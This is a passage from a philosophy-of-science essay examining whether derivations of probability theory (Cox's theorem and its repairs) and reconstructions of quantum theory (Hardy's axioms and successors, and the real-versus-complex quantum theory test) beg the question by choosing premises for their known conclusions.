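In his follow-up paper, Halpern argued that Cox's explicit assumption "makes matters worse". Cox had proved that any F that is associative for all numbers and sufficiently smooth is multiplication on some scale. That proof doesn't use the premise about "and", or anything else about belief. Someone who grants associativity for all numbers has therefore granted most of the product rule, leaving only the question of whether this F describes her beliefs.

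This is the closest Cox's derivation comes to begging the question. When three beliefs occur in a chain, a doubter has to accept the equation, because both sides describe the same proposition. For numbers that never occur in a chain, the equation describes none of her beliefs, and Halpern could find no reason to accept it except that it provably holds for numbers that do. The doubter does have a reason if she thinks one rule should cover both her current beliefs and any she might come to have.

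Halpern also drew attention to the equation that Cox used for "not", which comes from working out the belief that the runner gets out but fails to return in two ways. It has the same gap as the associativity equation. Halpern found it hard to regard as a natural requirement, and he knew of only one other discussion of it, by the logician Jeff Paris. By 1978 Cox no longer used the equation and instead required that S(x) = 1 − x. That makes the proof easier, but it assumes the rule for "not" that Cox had originally derived. Snow (2002), in *Associativity and normative credal probability*, attributes the equation's disappearance to advances in knowledge and changes in Cox's research interests.

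One way to rescue the theorem is to assume both equations outright. Halpern confirms that this works, including for finite sets of possibilities, given the usual conditions on F and S. But both assumptions concern numbers that may not correspond to anything the agent believes.

### Filling in the missing beliefs

The alternative is to require that enough beliefs occur. Paris had already published a rigorous proof of this kind in 1994, remarking that Cox's was "not, perhaps, as rigorous as some pedants might prefer". He added a density condition, which requires that for any three numbers between 0 and 1, and any margin of error, however small, there is a chain of three steps in which the agent's beliefs match the three numbers to within that margin. Since F is continuous, associativity for these chains then extends to all numbers between 0 and 1.

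No finite set of possibilities can satisfy this condition. Terenin and Draper (2015), in *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability*, complain that it excludes even a pair of fair dice. Two dice can fall in 36 ways, so every belief about them is a fraction with a denominator of at most 36, and none lies between 0 and 1/36. Yet the rules of probability apply to dice, so density is a structural axiom. Paris himself didn't find it very appealing, and Halpern objected that many domains that interest AI researchers are finite.

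Halpern considered two ways to soften the condition. One is to let the agent add irrelevant events, such as tosses of a fair coin, until her beliefs are dense. Leonard Savage used a similar device in his theory of choice. If her extended beliefs satisfy all of Paris's conditions, then her original beliefs are probabilities on some scale. Halpern objected that this requires the agent to have beliefs about events she was never interested in, and to extend her beliefs in a way that satisfies Paris's conditions.

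The other is to require the same F and S for every subject she might think about. Each subject can then be finite, as long as there are infinitely many subjects and together they supply the missing chains. Halpern thought this was perhaps the most reasonable of the additions, and close to what Cox and Jaynes had in mind. He still called all the sufficient sets of assumptions he had found "rather strong and, arguably, not natural". They all exclude an agent who recognizes only a limited number of grades of belief, such as "impossible", "unlikely", "likely" and "certain".

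Van Horn took the opposite view in his 2003 guide to the theorem. He explicitly required universality, meaning that the system must be able to handle three unrelated propositions whose plausibilities come from a set with no gaps. He argued that a system of plausible reasoning that worked for only one subject would be of little value, just as mathematics would have made little progress if each new field had needed new rules of deduction. He also remarked that Halpern never explained why anyone would want only finitely many grades of plausibility.

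Van Horn argued further that even a single finite subject can give rise to infinitely many degrees of belief, because the agent's information can vary. How strongly she should believe that a radioactive atom will decay within the next hour depends on its half-life, which could take any value in a continuous range before she measures it. Snow had made a similar point. Facts about the world determine these degrees of belief, so the agent can adopt them without being able to feel the difference between beliefs of 0.5 and 0.5000001.

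This answers the objection that the agent can't have enough grades, but she might still not need them. At any one time she has one state of information and finitely many beliefs about her subject. Van Horn's argument works because he requires F to stay the same when her information changes. This requirement is reasonable for anyone meant to follow a general method, as the example of the bag suggests, since an agent who became inconsistent when told about a few coloured balls would be a poor model of rationality. It is less compelling for a device that answers only a fixed list of questions, because its F just summarises a table of numbers.

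Other added assumptions are more restrictive. Nir Friedman suggested to Halpern that the theorem might hold in finite domains if no two different conditional beliefs were ever equal. This would rule out Halpern's counterexample, which depends on coincidences such as the two appearances of 3/5 in the table. But it would also rule out an agent who considers all six faces of a die equally likely.

### Repeating the same event

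Terenin and Draper replace density with a requirement about repetition. If an agent's beliefs about one trial satisfy the other axioms, they must extend consistently to two separate trials, with F combining the beliefs about each. Repeating this step extends beliefs about one die to any number of dice.

Repetition fills the gaps. Suppose the agent's degree of belief that a coin will land heads is ½. For one, two and three tosses, her degrees of belief that it will land heads every time are ½, ¼ and ⅛, and they shrink towards 0 as the number of tosses grows. Her degrees of belief that it will land tails at least once are ½, ¾ and ⅞, and they approach 1. By combining such beliefs, she can get as close as she likes to any number between 0 and 1. The requirement covers dice and other finite cases, though Terenin and Draper acknowledge that it does so by making finite sets behave like infinite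 ones. It also brings repeated events back into a theory that Cox designed to do without them, although the agent only has to imagine them.

Another of their axioms, on continuity, lets them derive countable additivity, which earlier versions lacked. Countable additivity means that the probabilities of an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events add up to the probability that one of them happens. For example, the probability that a die eventually shows a six is the sum of the probabilities that the first six comes on roll 1, roll 2, roll 3 and so on.

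Terenin and Draper also say that they prove strict monotonicity instead of assuming it, but their proof has a gap. The woman with the three keys, whose only grades of belief are 0, ½ and 1, is a counter-model. If she faces a second door with three keys of its own, she is neither sure that the first key opens the first door nor able to rule it out, so her belief is ½. Her belief is also ½ that the second door's first key opens that door, and ½ that both first keys work, so the weakest-link rule gives the right answer. With any number of doors, she still satisfies all five axioms as Terenin and Draper wrote them, but her beliefs aren't probabilities on any scale.

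One way to exclude her is to read the continuity axiom more strictly, so that a proposition always becomes more credible when it gains another way to be true. Then "the first or second key" has to be more credible than "the first key". But this requirement is a form of strict monotonicity, so the theorem still assumes it.

### Starting from different premises

Two later derivations avoid the associativity equation. Dupré and Tipler (2009), in *New Axioms for Rigorous Bayesian Probability*, extend the theory from propositions to unknown quantities, such as tomorrow's temperature, and give each quantity a "plausible value". Multiplying a quantity by a number and adding a constant does the same to its plausible value, a property they call strong rescaling. For example, if the plausible value of tomorrow's temperature is 20 degrees Celsius, it is also 68 degrees Fahrenheit.

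To derive the rule for "not", we can treat a proposition as a quantity that is 1 if true and 0 if false. Then not-A is 1 − A, so the belief in not-A is 1 minus the belief in A.

The derivation of the product rule is slightly longer. Suppose a contract pays an unknown amount, but only if it rains. Dupré and Tipler assume that the contract's plausible value depends only on the plausible value of the payment given rain, as long as the belief in rain stays fixed. If the payment's plausible value given rain is $10, the contract therefore has the same plausible value as one that pays exactly $10 if it rains. By strong rescaling, that value is $10 times the belief in rain. The same reasoning applies to any amount, so the contract's plausible value is always the plausible value of the payment given rain times the belief in rain. Let the payment be $1 if the train is late and nothing otherwise. The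 belief that it rains and the train is late then equals the belief that the train is late given rain times the belief in rain.

This proof doesn't assume smoothness, density or associativity, and it applies to finite domains. Dupré and Tipler call it trivial and regard this as an advantage. Halpern's agent can't satisfy their axioms, because her beliefs in group D break the product rule.

However, Dupré and Tipler's axioms are already close to the idea of an average. Suppose someone takes the plausible value to be the median, the middle outcome when outcomes are ranked and weighted by probability. She accepts strong rescaling, since medians change with the units just as averages do, but she rejects the assumption about the contract. Suppose rain is 60% likely. One contract pays $10 whenever it rains, and another pays $10 in only 60% of the cases in which it rains. Given rain, the median payment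 is $10 for both. Before she knows whether it will rain, the first contract has a 60% chance of paying, so its median is $10, while the second has a 36% chance, so its median is zero. The assumption therefore excludes the median, one of the main alternatives to averaging. This makes the derivation of little use to someone who wants to argue for expected utility, which is an average.

Van Horn (2017), in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, drops F and S and tries to extend ordinary logic directly. He asks how credible a statement A is when all that one knows is some premise X, and he makes four requirements:

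1. Replacing A or X with a logically equivalent statement makes no difference.
2. Introducing a new symbol as shorthand for some statement makes no difference to statements that don't use the symbol.
3. Adding irrelevant information to X makes no difference.
4. If A implies B, given X, but B doesn't imply A, then A is strictly less credible than B.

Van Horn proves, rather than assumes, that degrees of belief are numbers and that any two of them are comparable. His requirements also determine the probabilities themselves, which Cox's did not. The probability of A given X is the number of cases in which both are true divided by the number in which X is true. If X is the information that exactly one of three keys opens a door, each key has a probability of ⅓ of opening it.

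The first two requirements imply that only the numbers of cases matter. The third implies that only their ratio matters, because an irrelevant fact multiplies both numbers equally. If someone adds an unrelated coin toss to the problem of the keys, there are six cases, and each key works in two of them, so one in three must be as credible as two in six. The fourth implies that a larger ratio is more credible. To compare ⅓ with ½, one can rewrite them as two cases in six and three cases in six, and three cases are more credible than two of the same three.

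The imaginary coin tosses have returned as irrelevant information, and Van Horn's language has infinitely many symbols for them. But the assumption is milder than before, because the agent needn't have any view about the coin in advance. She only has to keep her beliefs about the keys unchanged when somebody mentions it. The fourth requirement keeps strict monotonicity in a form that is easier to judge, and it explicitly excludes the woman with the three keys.

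Comparability follows because only X is allowed to influence the answer. An agent may find two propositions hard to compare because of hunches or experience that she can't put into words, and Van Horn's approach excludes these. He leaves open whether all relevant information can be expressed as propositions.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who spent years looking for a logical definition of probability, rejected counting cases because it seemed to make learning impossible. If each draw from a bag is represented only by a symbol unrelated to the others, the probability that the next ball is white remains ½ however many white balls have come before.

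Van Horn replies that anyone who expects to learn from the draws must know something that connects them, and that X should include that knowledge. Suppose the bag holds two balls, that zero, one or two of them are white, and that someone draws a ball, puts it back and draws again. Three possible contents and four possible pairs of draws for each make 12 cases. The first draw is white in six of these, and the second is white too in five of the six. So the probability that the second draw is white rises from ½ to ⅚ once the first is white.

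The reply shows that learning is possible, but the result depends heavily on the wording of X. If X treats the colour of each ball as a separate question, there are four possible contents instead of three, because either ball could be the only white one. Of the resulting 16 cases, the first draw is white in eight and both draws are white in six, so the probability rises only to ¾. Van Horn would say that the two versions of X contain different information, which is the same answer he gave to Shafer's example of life around Sirius. The agent must still decide which information she has.

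### What happened to the conclusion

None of these repairs weakened the conclusion that reasonable beliefs are probabilities on some scale. When the premises proved insufficient, theorists added to them or replaced them. Some also strengthened the conclusion. Dupré and Tipler extended it to unknown quantities, Terenin and Draper to infinite sums, and Van Horn to particular numerical values. Halpern raised the possibility of keeping Cox's original conditions and describing all the systems that satisfy them, but he doubted that this would be of much practical interest.

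This is what one would expect if the theorists were working towards a known result, and none of them concealed it. It isn't evidence that the result is wrong. Halpern told the mailing list that he remained "a fan of probability" and thought there were many other justifications for using it. But the number of successful proofs is only limited evidence for the result, because the proofs aren't independent. Many of the repairs rely on irrelevant or repeated events, and nearly all of them need some form of strict monotonicity. People who preferred other conclusions also found axioms for them. Van Horn's 2003 guide reports that Philippe Smets proposed requirements that lead to belief functions, and that Snow showed that relaxing strict monotonicity and the premise about "not" allows a version of possibility theory.

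In 1999 Halpern asked that anyone who relies on an argument like Cox's list its assumptions carefully, and complained that very few people did. Short statements of the theorem still tend to omit them. CNRS's *Cox theorem*, an undated web page on Bayesian programming, includes two postulates about how plausibilities change. One is that when A becomes more plausible, not-A becomes less so. The other is that when A becomes more plausible and B given A stays the same, "A and B" becomes more plausible. The page presents the sum and product rules as the only ones compatible with its postulates. Halpern's agent satisfies both postulates but breaks the product rule, so these two can't support that conclusion without a further condition such as density. The "only consistent extension" claim in *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* needs a similar qualification. It is defensible if "consistent"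 covers something like Van Horn's four requirements, but few readers would expect the word to include a rule about irrelevant coin tosses.

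## Hardy's five axioms for quantum theory and their successors

Experiments already justify quantum theory, so physicists who derive it, unlike Cox, don't need the derivation to justify their conclusion. They want one because the textbook rules look arbitrary. The rules represent the state of a system, such as an atom, by a vector in a Hilbert space, an abstract space with complex numbers as coordinates. A formula with no obvious origin turns these vectors into probabilities. A reconstruction derives the rules from premises about what happens when people prepare, transform and measure systems.

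The usual model is special relativity. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had published its formulas before 1905, but physicists disputed what the formulas meant until Einstein derived them from a few principles, including the constancy of the speed of light. In *On the notion of reconstruction of quantum theory*, Grinbaum credits this derivation with ending the dispute and hopes for a similar one for quantum theory. The precedent also bears on the charge of working backwards, since physicists don't think less of Einstein's principles for yielding formulas that were already in print.

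### Two ways to assume Hilbert space

In the 1950s the mathematician George Mackey set out nine axioms for quantum theory. Some are modest. One, for example, implies that two states are the same if they give the same probabilities for every measurement. The seventh concerns "questions", which are measurements that answer yes or no. Some questions imply others: if a particle is in the left half of a box, it is in the box. Mackey's seventh axiom says that the questions of quantum theory, ordered in this way, have exactly the structure of the closed subspaces of an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space. (A subspace is a line or plane through the origin, or a counterpart with more dimensions.)

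According to Grinbaum, Mackey wanted to state quantum theory precisely, not to explain it. As an explanation, this axiom would beg the question, because someone who wonders why Hilbert space describes nature has no reason to grant it. Later writers replaced the axiom with assumptions about how propositions combine. Grinbaum finds these easier to understand but thinks they are more about language than about the physical world.

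Hilbert space can also enter less visibly. In 2002 Rob Clifton, Jeffrey Bub and Hans Halvorson derived features of quantum theory from three prohibitions. Nobody can use a measurement to send information faster than light. Nobody can "broadcast" an arbitrary unknown state, which would mean turning one system in that state into two. And no scheme for bit commitment is perfectly secure. (In bit commitment, one person locks in a yes or a no that the other can't read until later.)

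None of these mentions Hilbert space, but Clifton, Bub and Halvorson stated them for systems already described by C*-algebras. These are mathematical structures whose elements combine linearly, with complex coefficients, and they lead to a Hilbert space by a standard construction. Grinbaum objects that choosing this framework tacitly assumes a great deal of the theory. He also suspects a hidden premise in the wording, because Clifton, Bub and Halvorson seem to treat "distinct" as meaning "distant".

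### Two numbers for every system

In 2001 the physicist Lucien Hardy started from much less in *Quantum Theory From Five Reasonable Axioms*. He imagined three devices in a row. The first prepares a system and releases it when someone presses a button, the second may transform it, and the third measures it and displays a number. He defines a system's state as whatever determines the probability of every result that any measuring device could display.

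Hardy describes each type of system by two whole numbers:

- N is the largest number of states that a single measurement can reliably tell apart.
- K is the smallest number of probabilities that is enough to fix the state.

A shorter account from later that year, Hardy's *Why Quantum Theory?*, works out both numbers for simple cases. The classical case is a bit, which could be a ball in one of two boxes. One look tells the two positions apart, so N is 2. The state consists of the probabilities of finding the ball in each box, so K is also 2. (One probability would be enough if the ball were always there, but Hardy allows for the possibility that nobody pressed the button.)

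The quantum case is a qubit, such as the spin of an electron. An experimenter can measure the spin along any direction and always gets one of two results, up or down. N is again 2, but specifying the state takes four probabilities.

| State | Up along z | Down along z | Up along x | Up along y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up along z | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Down along z | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Up along x | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ |
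| Up or down along z, decided by a coin toss | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

The last two rows show why measuring along z isn't enough. Both states give even odds along z, but one of them is certain to be up along x.

The last row is a mixture, which means an experimenter can produce it by choosing at random between other states. A state that nobody can produce this way is pure. The ball has only two pure states, one for each box, while an electron has infinitely many. If we plot an electron's probabilities of up along x, y and z as a point in a cube with sides of length 1, the possible states fill the largest sphere that fits inside the cube, and the pure states form its surface. The corners of the cube are outside the sphere, so no electron is certain to be up along all three directions.

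### The five axioms

Hardy assumes the following.

1. Probabilities: if an experimenter repeats the same preparation and the same measurement many times, the frequency of each result settles down to the same value every time.
2. Simplicity: K depends only on N, and for each N it has the smallest value consistent with the axioms.
3. Subspaces: a system restricted to M of its distinguishable states behaves like any other system with M distinguishable states. A ball that could be in five boxes but never enters the last two is equivalent to a ball with three boxes.
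4. Composite systems: when two systems form a larger one, their values of N multiply, and so do their values of K.
5. Continuity: for any two pure states of a system, there is a continuous and reversible transformation that turns one into the other.

Two dice illustrate half of the fourth axiom, since they can land in 6 × 6 = 36 distinguishable ways. The rule for K is less obvious. Hardy defends it partly by arguing that there should be no more entanglement than necessary. Entanglement is a quantum connection between systems that no mixture of separate states can reproduce, so this defence would mean little to someone who had never heard of quantum theory. But the axiom can also be stated in ordinary terms, as the claim that combining two systems creates no new degrees of freedom.

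The electron satisfies the fifth axiom, but the ball does not. A magnetic field can turn a spin smoothly from up along z, through up along x, to down along z, keeping it in a pure state throughout. The ball has no such path, because any state between "certainly in the left box" and "certainly in the right box" is a mixture.

Hardy claimed that a nineteenth-century theorist could have found these axioms reasonable without any of the experiments that led to quantum theory. If he is right, the axioms pass the test of being acceptable to someone who doubts the conclusion.

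### From the axioms to the qubit

The proof relies mainly on combining the third and fourth axioms. The third implies that K(N), the value of K for a system with N distinguishable states, increases with N. The fourth implies that K(N × M) = K(N) × K(M). Together, these conditions leave very few possibilities for the function K(N). Suppose that K(2) is 4, as it is for a qubit, and consider what K(3) could be.

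- Since 9 is more than 8, K(9) is more than K(8). So K(3)² is more than 4³ = 64, and K(3) is more than 8.
- Since 3⁵ = 243 is less than 2⁸ = 256, K(3)⁵ is less than 4⁸ = 65,536, and K(3) is less than 10.

So K(3) must be 9. If K(2) were 3, the same reasoning would put K(3) in the range from 5.1 to 5.8, which contains no whole number. Hardy proves in general that K = N^r for some whole number r.

If r is 1, K equals N, as it does for the ball. Hardy shows that the probabilities that define a pure state would then have to add up to 1, and so would their squares. Even odds fail, because ½ + ½ is 1 but ¼ + ¼ is ½. One probability must be 1 and the rest 0, so the pure states are isolated points and continuity is impossible. The axiom of simplicity then gives the next value, r = 2.

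To apply the simplicity axiom, Hardy needs to know that some theory with r = 2 satisfies the other axioms, and he knows this because quantum theory does. This isn't circular, since the standard way to show that axioms are consistent is to produce something that satisfies them. A theorist who had never heard of quantum theory could have tried r = 2, followed the rest of the proof and checked the resulting theory against the axioms.

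The rest of the proof begins with N = 2 and K = 4. Once we know that the system is present, three numbers specify its state, so we can picture the states as a solid body in ordinary space. Hardy shows that the pure states satisfy an equation whose solutions form either an ellipsoid, which is closed, or an open surface. The open surface is impossible because it can't be the boundary of a set that contains all the mixtures of its members. A suitable choice of measurements turns the ellipsoid into a sphere, which gives the qubit.

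The structure of larger systems then follows from the subspaces axiom, because any two distinguishable states of a larger system have to behave like a qubit. A system with three distinguishable states therefore takes nine numbers to describe, one for each state and two for each of the three pairs. Hardy goes on to derive the formula for probabilities, the rule for combining systems and the permitted transformations.

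If we delete the word "continuous" from the fifth axiom, the axioms give classical probability theory, because r = 1 becomes possible and the simplicity axiom selects it. Hardy found this striking, but both the quantum and classical results depend heavily on the simplicity axiom. Without that axiom, continuity would only exclude r = 1 and leave every higher value open.

Hardy also looked for counter-models by checking the axioms against rival theories. In a version of quantum theory that uses quaternions, which have four components where complex numbers have two, a two-state system has K = 6 and a pair of them has K = 28, below the 36 that the fourth axiom requires. In a version with only real numbers, the pair has K = 10, above the required 9. Counter-models were part of this work from the start, whereas Halpern's counterexample came more than fifty years after Cox's proof.

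### What an early draft reveals

Hardy's October 2000 draft, *Can We Obtain Quantum Theory From Reasonable Axioms?*, shows how the list developed. It reaches the same conclusion from nine axioms. Some are trivial, such as the axiom that probabilities lie between 0 and 1. Two look like assumptions added to make a proof work.

- The mapping axiom says that a linear rule connects each pure state with a measurement that identifies it. Hardy conceded that this was not logically necessary, and mentioned as an advantage that it treats states and measurements symmetrically.
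- The exhaustiveness axiom says that any state, measurement or transformation that is consistent with the other axioms actually exists.

In the 2001 paper, Hardy proves the mapping rule from the other axioms and no longer lists exhaustiveness. He changed the premises but kept the conclusion, so he was clearly working towards a known result. But his revision made the premises fewer and less contrived, while the defenders of phlogiston did the opposite with theirs.

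The draft's version of simplicity is also more elaborate. Hardy assigns one number to each distinguishable state, then as many extra numbers as necessary to each pair of states, then to each group of three, and assumes that this sequence ends as early as possible. A system with four distinguishable states contains six pairs, and each pair contributes K(2) − 2 extra numbers, so if the sequence ends at pairs, K(4) = 4 + 6 × (K(2) − 2). But K(4) must also equal K(2)², so K(2) must be either 2, as in classical probability, or 4, as in quantum theory. If the sequence continued to groups of three, K = N³ would also be a solution.

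In both versions, Hardy plainly states the purpose of the continuity axiom. He writes that he will use it to rule out theories that "do not correspond to quantum theory", including classical probability.

### Getting rid of simplicity

Of the five axioms, simplicity looks most like a device for reaching a known answer. It refers to "the axioms", so nobody can tell what it requires without first working out what the other axioms allow. Hardy admitted in November 2001 that its status was "slightly awkward" and suggested calling it a meta-axiom.

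Hardy also described how his simplicity axiom could be false. Quantum theory contains classical probability as a special case, and a theory in which K = N³ might likewise contain quantum theory. Such a theory could be true and agree with every experiment so far. Preferring simple theories is a reasonable way for a physicist to choose what to work on, but it can't show that nature has no further degrees of freedom.

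Nobody knew at the time whether the simplicity axiom was necessary. Showing that it was would have required a theory that satisfies the other four axioms with r = 3 or more. In *Reconstructing Quantum Theory*, Hardy (2013) recalls that he tried for many years to construct such a theory, to prove that none exists, or to find a better axiom that would exclude them. He also describes simplicity as less reasonable than the other axioms. Other physicists solved the problem in three different ways.

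Giulio Chiribella, Giacomo Mauro D'Ariano and Paolo Perinotti found in 2009 that an argument about teleportation could replace it in some settings, and in 2010 they published postulates that didn't need it. Teleportation transfers a state from one system to another using an entangled pair and a joint measurement. In Hardy's adaptation of their argument, one version of the procedure succeeds with probability ⅛ on any non-classical two-state system, whatever the state. If an experimenter feeds the entangled pair straight into the joint measurement, the rules for combining probabilities imply that the chance of the successful result is K/8. Hardy shows by another route that this chance can't be more than ½. So K is at most 4, which excludes r = 3, where K would be 8.

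Borivoje Dakić and Časlav Brukner assumed instead that every state of a two-state system is a mixture of states that a measurement can perfectly distinguish. The electron satisfies this because any point inside a ball lies on a line through the centre, and the ends of that line are perfectly distinguishable pure states. Hardy notes a technical problem in their proof involving an unusual group of rotations in seven dimensions. The body of states would also have seven dimensions if r were 3, because K would be 8 and one of those numbers only records whether the system is present.

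Lluís Masanes and Markus Müller assumed that every mathematically well-defined measurement on a two-state system is possible. This assumption is a narrower form of the exhaustiveness axiom in Hardy's draft, which covered states and transformations as well as measurements, and applied to every system.

These results are good evidence against the suspicion that Hardy derived quantum theory only because he had added a contrived premise. He and others identified the weakest axiom, replaced it with different kinds of premises and reached the same theory. The replacements are also easier to judge, because a physicist can ask whether some conceivable measurement on a two-state system is impossible, but it is hard to know what would count as evidence that K has the smallest value the axioms allow.

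### Why continuity is still a problem

Someone who accepts classical physics might reasonably refuse the fifth axiom. Hardy defends it by saying that there are generally no jumps in physics. A classical physicist would agree, and add that the ball rolls from one box to the other through infinitely many positions in between. The two-box description is only an approximation, and it has jumps because it leaves out those positions.

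Hardy answers that the classical picture then needs infinitely many distinguishable states to carry out a finite process, such as a computer changing one bit of its memory. He thinks it would be extravagant of nature to use infinite resources for a finite calculation. This is an attractive idea, but few people in the nineteenth century would have had reason to believe that a physical system has only finitely many distinguishable states. Hardy is more careful in the October 2000 draft, where he says that a nineteenth-century physicist might have proposed the axioms if this feature of classical probability had troubled him.

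Grinbaum doubts that continuity has a clear physical meaning. Since it is the axiom that makes the theory quantum instead of classical, he concludes that Hardy's reconstruction is incomplete. He finds related assumptions in many other sets of axioms and thinks that they all introduce some mathematical abstraction at this point.

Hardy's 2013 postulates show how little depends on the exact choice. They are:

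1. Each pure state has exactly one result, among those of the most discriminating measurements, that is certain to occur for it, and each such result is certain for exactly one pure state.
2. Making the most discriminating measurement on each part of a system amounts to making one on the whole.
3. Measurements on the parts, together with the correlations between their results, are enough to determine the state of the whole.
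4. A reversible transformation can rearrange a full set of distinguishable states in any order.
5. Filters, which let some states through and block others, don't squash a varied set of states more than they have to.

Classical probability and quantum theory are the only theories that satisfy all five postulates. To single out quantum theory, Hardy says, we can add any requirement that quantum theory meets and classical probability doesn't. He chooses to add the word "compound" to the fourth postulate, so that it must be possible to carry out the rearrangement in two steps that each change something. An experimenter can turn an electron's spin upside down in two quarter turns. But the only reversible changes to a classical bit are swapping its two values and leaving it alone, so if we split the swap into two steps, one of them would have to change nothing. Hardy says that requiring more pure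 states than one measurement can distinguish would work equally well.

The success of the proof gives little support to a premise that so many others could replace, and a theorist who picks one of them is plainly picking it for its result. That does little harm here, because experiments can justify the last premise: they have already shown that classical probability doesn't describe electrons. The theorem is interesting because the other five premises exclude every theory except these two without mentioning anything specifically quantum.

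Chiribella, D'Ariano and Perinotti similarly set one postulate apart from their five axioms, which concern matters such as compressing information without loss. The postulate is that every mixed state of a system can arise from a pure state of a larger system, in essentially only one way. Classical systems don't allow this, because if we know everything about a pair of balls, we know everything about each ball.

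### How independent the lists are

Several lists of premises lead to quantum theory, but most share an important premise. Fuchs and Stacey (2014) compare several lists in *Some Negative Remarks on Operational Approaches to Quantum Theory* and point out that "local distinguishability", "locality", "tomographic locality" and "local tomography" keep recurring. These are all names for the third of Hardy's 2013 postulates, which is equivalent to the rule in his 2001 list that values of K multiply. If that premise were false, most of the derivations would fail.

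Hardy acknowledges that the lists of axioms overlap, with one physicist proving as a minor theorem what another assumes as a postulate. He compares the lists to different choices of coordinates for describing the same shape. On this view, we can learn something from the variety of lists about how the parts of quantum theory fit together, but the lists aren't independent pieces of evidence.

The lists also rest on similar frameworks. Hardy's postulates apply to circuits, which are pieces of apparatus connected by wires that carry systems. He states three background assumptions:

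- Every complete circuit has a probability, and this depends only on how the experimenter has set up the circuit.
- At least one type of system has more than one distinguishable state and a finite K.
- If experimenters can imitate a hypothetical piece of apparatus as closely as they like, then an exact version of it exists.

Hardy's 2001 definition of K made it finite by introducing it as a whole number. By 2013 finiteness was an explicit assumption, and Masanes and Müller also list a version of it among their requirements. The framework also assumes that apparatus has definite inputs and outputs and that no wire leads back to an earlier stage. These assumptions are much weaker than assuming C*-algebras, because both classical probability and quantum theory satisfy them.

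### Circularity and explanation

Grinbaum considers the charge that it is circular to derive quantum theory from principles that a physicist can judge plausible only after long practice with the theory. He denies that this is a vicious circle, because the principles don't have to be ultimate truths about nature. Physicists assume them in order to rebuild a particular theory, much as mathematicians now treat axioms as starting points rather than self-evident facts. The reasons for choosing the principles come from outside the derivation. A principle can also be basic in one theory and a consequence of another, as laws of thermodynamics are consequences of statistical physics.

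This is a good defence, but it lowers the standard that Hardy's axioms have to meet. If they only have to organize the theory, it doesn't matter that he chose them for their consequences. But the defence doesn't support his claim that a nineteenth-century physicist could have found them reasonable.

Christopher Fuchs has a different complaint. He had helped start the modern work on reconstruction by urging physicists to look for information-based reasons behind each textbook axiom. He expected a few pieces to resist such explanation and hoped these would reveal what quantum systems are really like. In a 2011 talk, which Fuchs and Stacey later published, he praised the new derivations but said none of them went for the "jugular vein" of quantum theory. Local tomography doesn't strike Fuchs as strange at all, whereas Einstein's principles are startling because it is hard to see how the speed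 of light could be the same for observers moving relative to each other.

He would prefer an axiom expressing the physicist Asher Peres's slogan that unperformed experiments have no results. On this view, a measurement helps to create its result rather than just revealing a value that was already there. Fuchs's own provisional attempt begins with a reworked version of quantum theory's formula for probabilities, and he was still looking for the postulates to complete it. His starting point is therefore closer to quantum theory itself than Hardy's is.

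Answering Fuchs's complaint tends to make it harder to answer the charge of begging the question. A doubter can easily accept bland premises, but they may not show her where the strangeness of the conclusion comes from. A startling premise would show her, but she would have less reason to grant it in advance. Einstein avoided this problem because experiments supported his startling principle independently of the theory he derived from it.

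A successful reconstruction may also be less impressive because the theorists knew which theory they were trying to derive. They could revise their premises until they reached it, so somebody was likely to succeed eventually. Success wasn't automatic, since David Hilbert, John von Neumann and Lothar Nordheim had published an axiomatic treatment as early as 1927, and Hardy couldn't replace one unsatisfactory axiom for years. But difficulty isn't evidence of truth, and deriving a known theory can't yield new predictions.

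Hardy accepts this and says the real test will be whether the work helps physicists find a theory of quantum gravity, which would have to account for new data. He expects that such a theory might not always determine which of two events comes first. Physicists would then have no general way to tell a preparation from a measurement, and he suspects that the present postulates, which treat the two differently, are not yet the deepest ones.

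## Complex numbers and the Born rule: two disputes over a premise

Hardy's rule that values of K multiply excludes a version of quantum theory that uses only real numbers. Since 2021 physicists have argued over whether experiments also exclude that version, and the answer depends on a premise about how parts combine into a whole. An older dispute over where quantum probabilities come from depends on a premise about what a rational agent may ignore.

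A complex number is the sum of a real number and a multiple of i, the square root of −1. Engineers use complex numbers to simplify calculations about waves, but they could do the calculations without them. In quantum theory, complex numbers are part of the basic description of a state, because its coordinates are complex. Erwin Schrödinger disliked this and wrote in 1926 that the quantum state was "surely fundamentally a real function".

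### Why real numbers fail the count

Real quantum theory keeps the textbook rules but allows only real coordinates. One of those rules, the tensor product, combines two systems by multiplying each coordinate of one by each coordinate of the other. States (a, b) and (c, d) combine into (ac, ad, bc, bd), and the pair can also be in sums of such states.

Four numbers specify an electron's spin, and three of them can be its averages along x, y and z. The expression for spin along y contains i, so real quantum theory has no such measurement, and K falls from 4 to 3.

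For two electrons, K should then be 3 × 3 = 9. One number records whether the pair is present, four give the two electrons' spins along x and z, and four give the correlations between those spins. But the tensor product also allows a tenth number, the correlation between the two spins along y, because its expression contains i twice and i × i is −1, which is real. In general, K in the real theory is N(N + 1)/2 instead of N², so it is 3 for N = 2 and 10 for N = 4.

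Separate measurements on the two systems can't detect the tenth number. *Clarifications on the Experimental Status of Real Quantum Theory* (Hoffreumon and Woods, 2026) gives an example in which this correlation is the only connection between the systems. Any measurement on one system gives results independent of any measurement on the other, yet the state differs from that of two unconnected systems.

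### A test with two sources

The extra number doesn't by itself lead to different predictions. A complex number is a pair of real numbers, so a physicist using the real-number theory can attach an extra two-level system to each particle to keep track of the real and imaginary parts. This reproduces the results of any experiment on a single system. It also works when one source sends particles to several laboratories, because the source can send each laboratory an extra system and correlate all these systems.

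*Quantum theory based on real numbers can be experimentally falsified* (Renou, Trillo and colleagues, 2021) presents an arrangement with two sources where this fails.

1. One source sends an entangled pair of particles to Alice and Bob, and the other sends a pair to Bob and Charlie.
2. Bob measures his two particles jointly and gets one of four results. This leaves Alice's and Charlie's particles entangled, although they have never met.
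3. Alice chooses among three measurements and Charlie among six. They combine their correlations, for each of Bob's results, into a score.

The complex theory allows a score of up to 6√2, or about 8.49. In the real theory the score can't exceed about 7.66, however many dimensions the systems have. To match the complex theory's score, the extra systems would have to be entangled across both sources, but Renou and colleagues assume that independent sources share no entanglement. Experiments in 2022 exceeded the real theory's limit, one with a score of 8.09.

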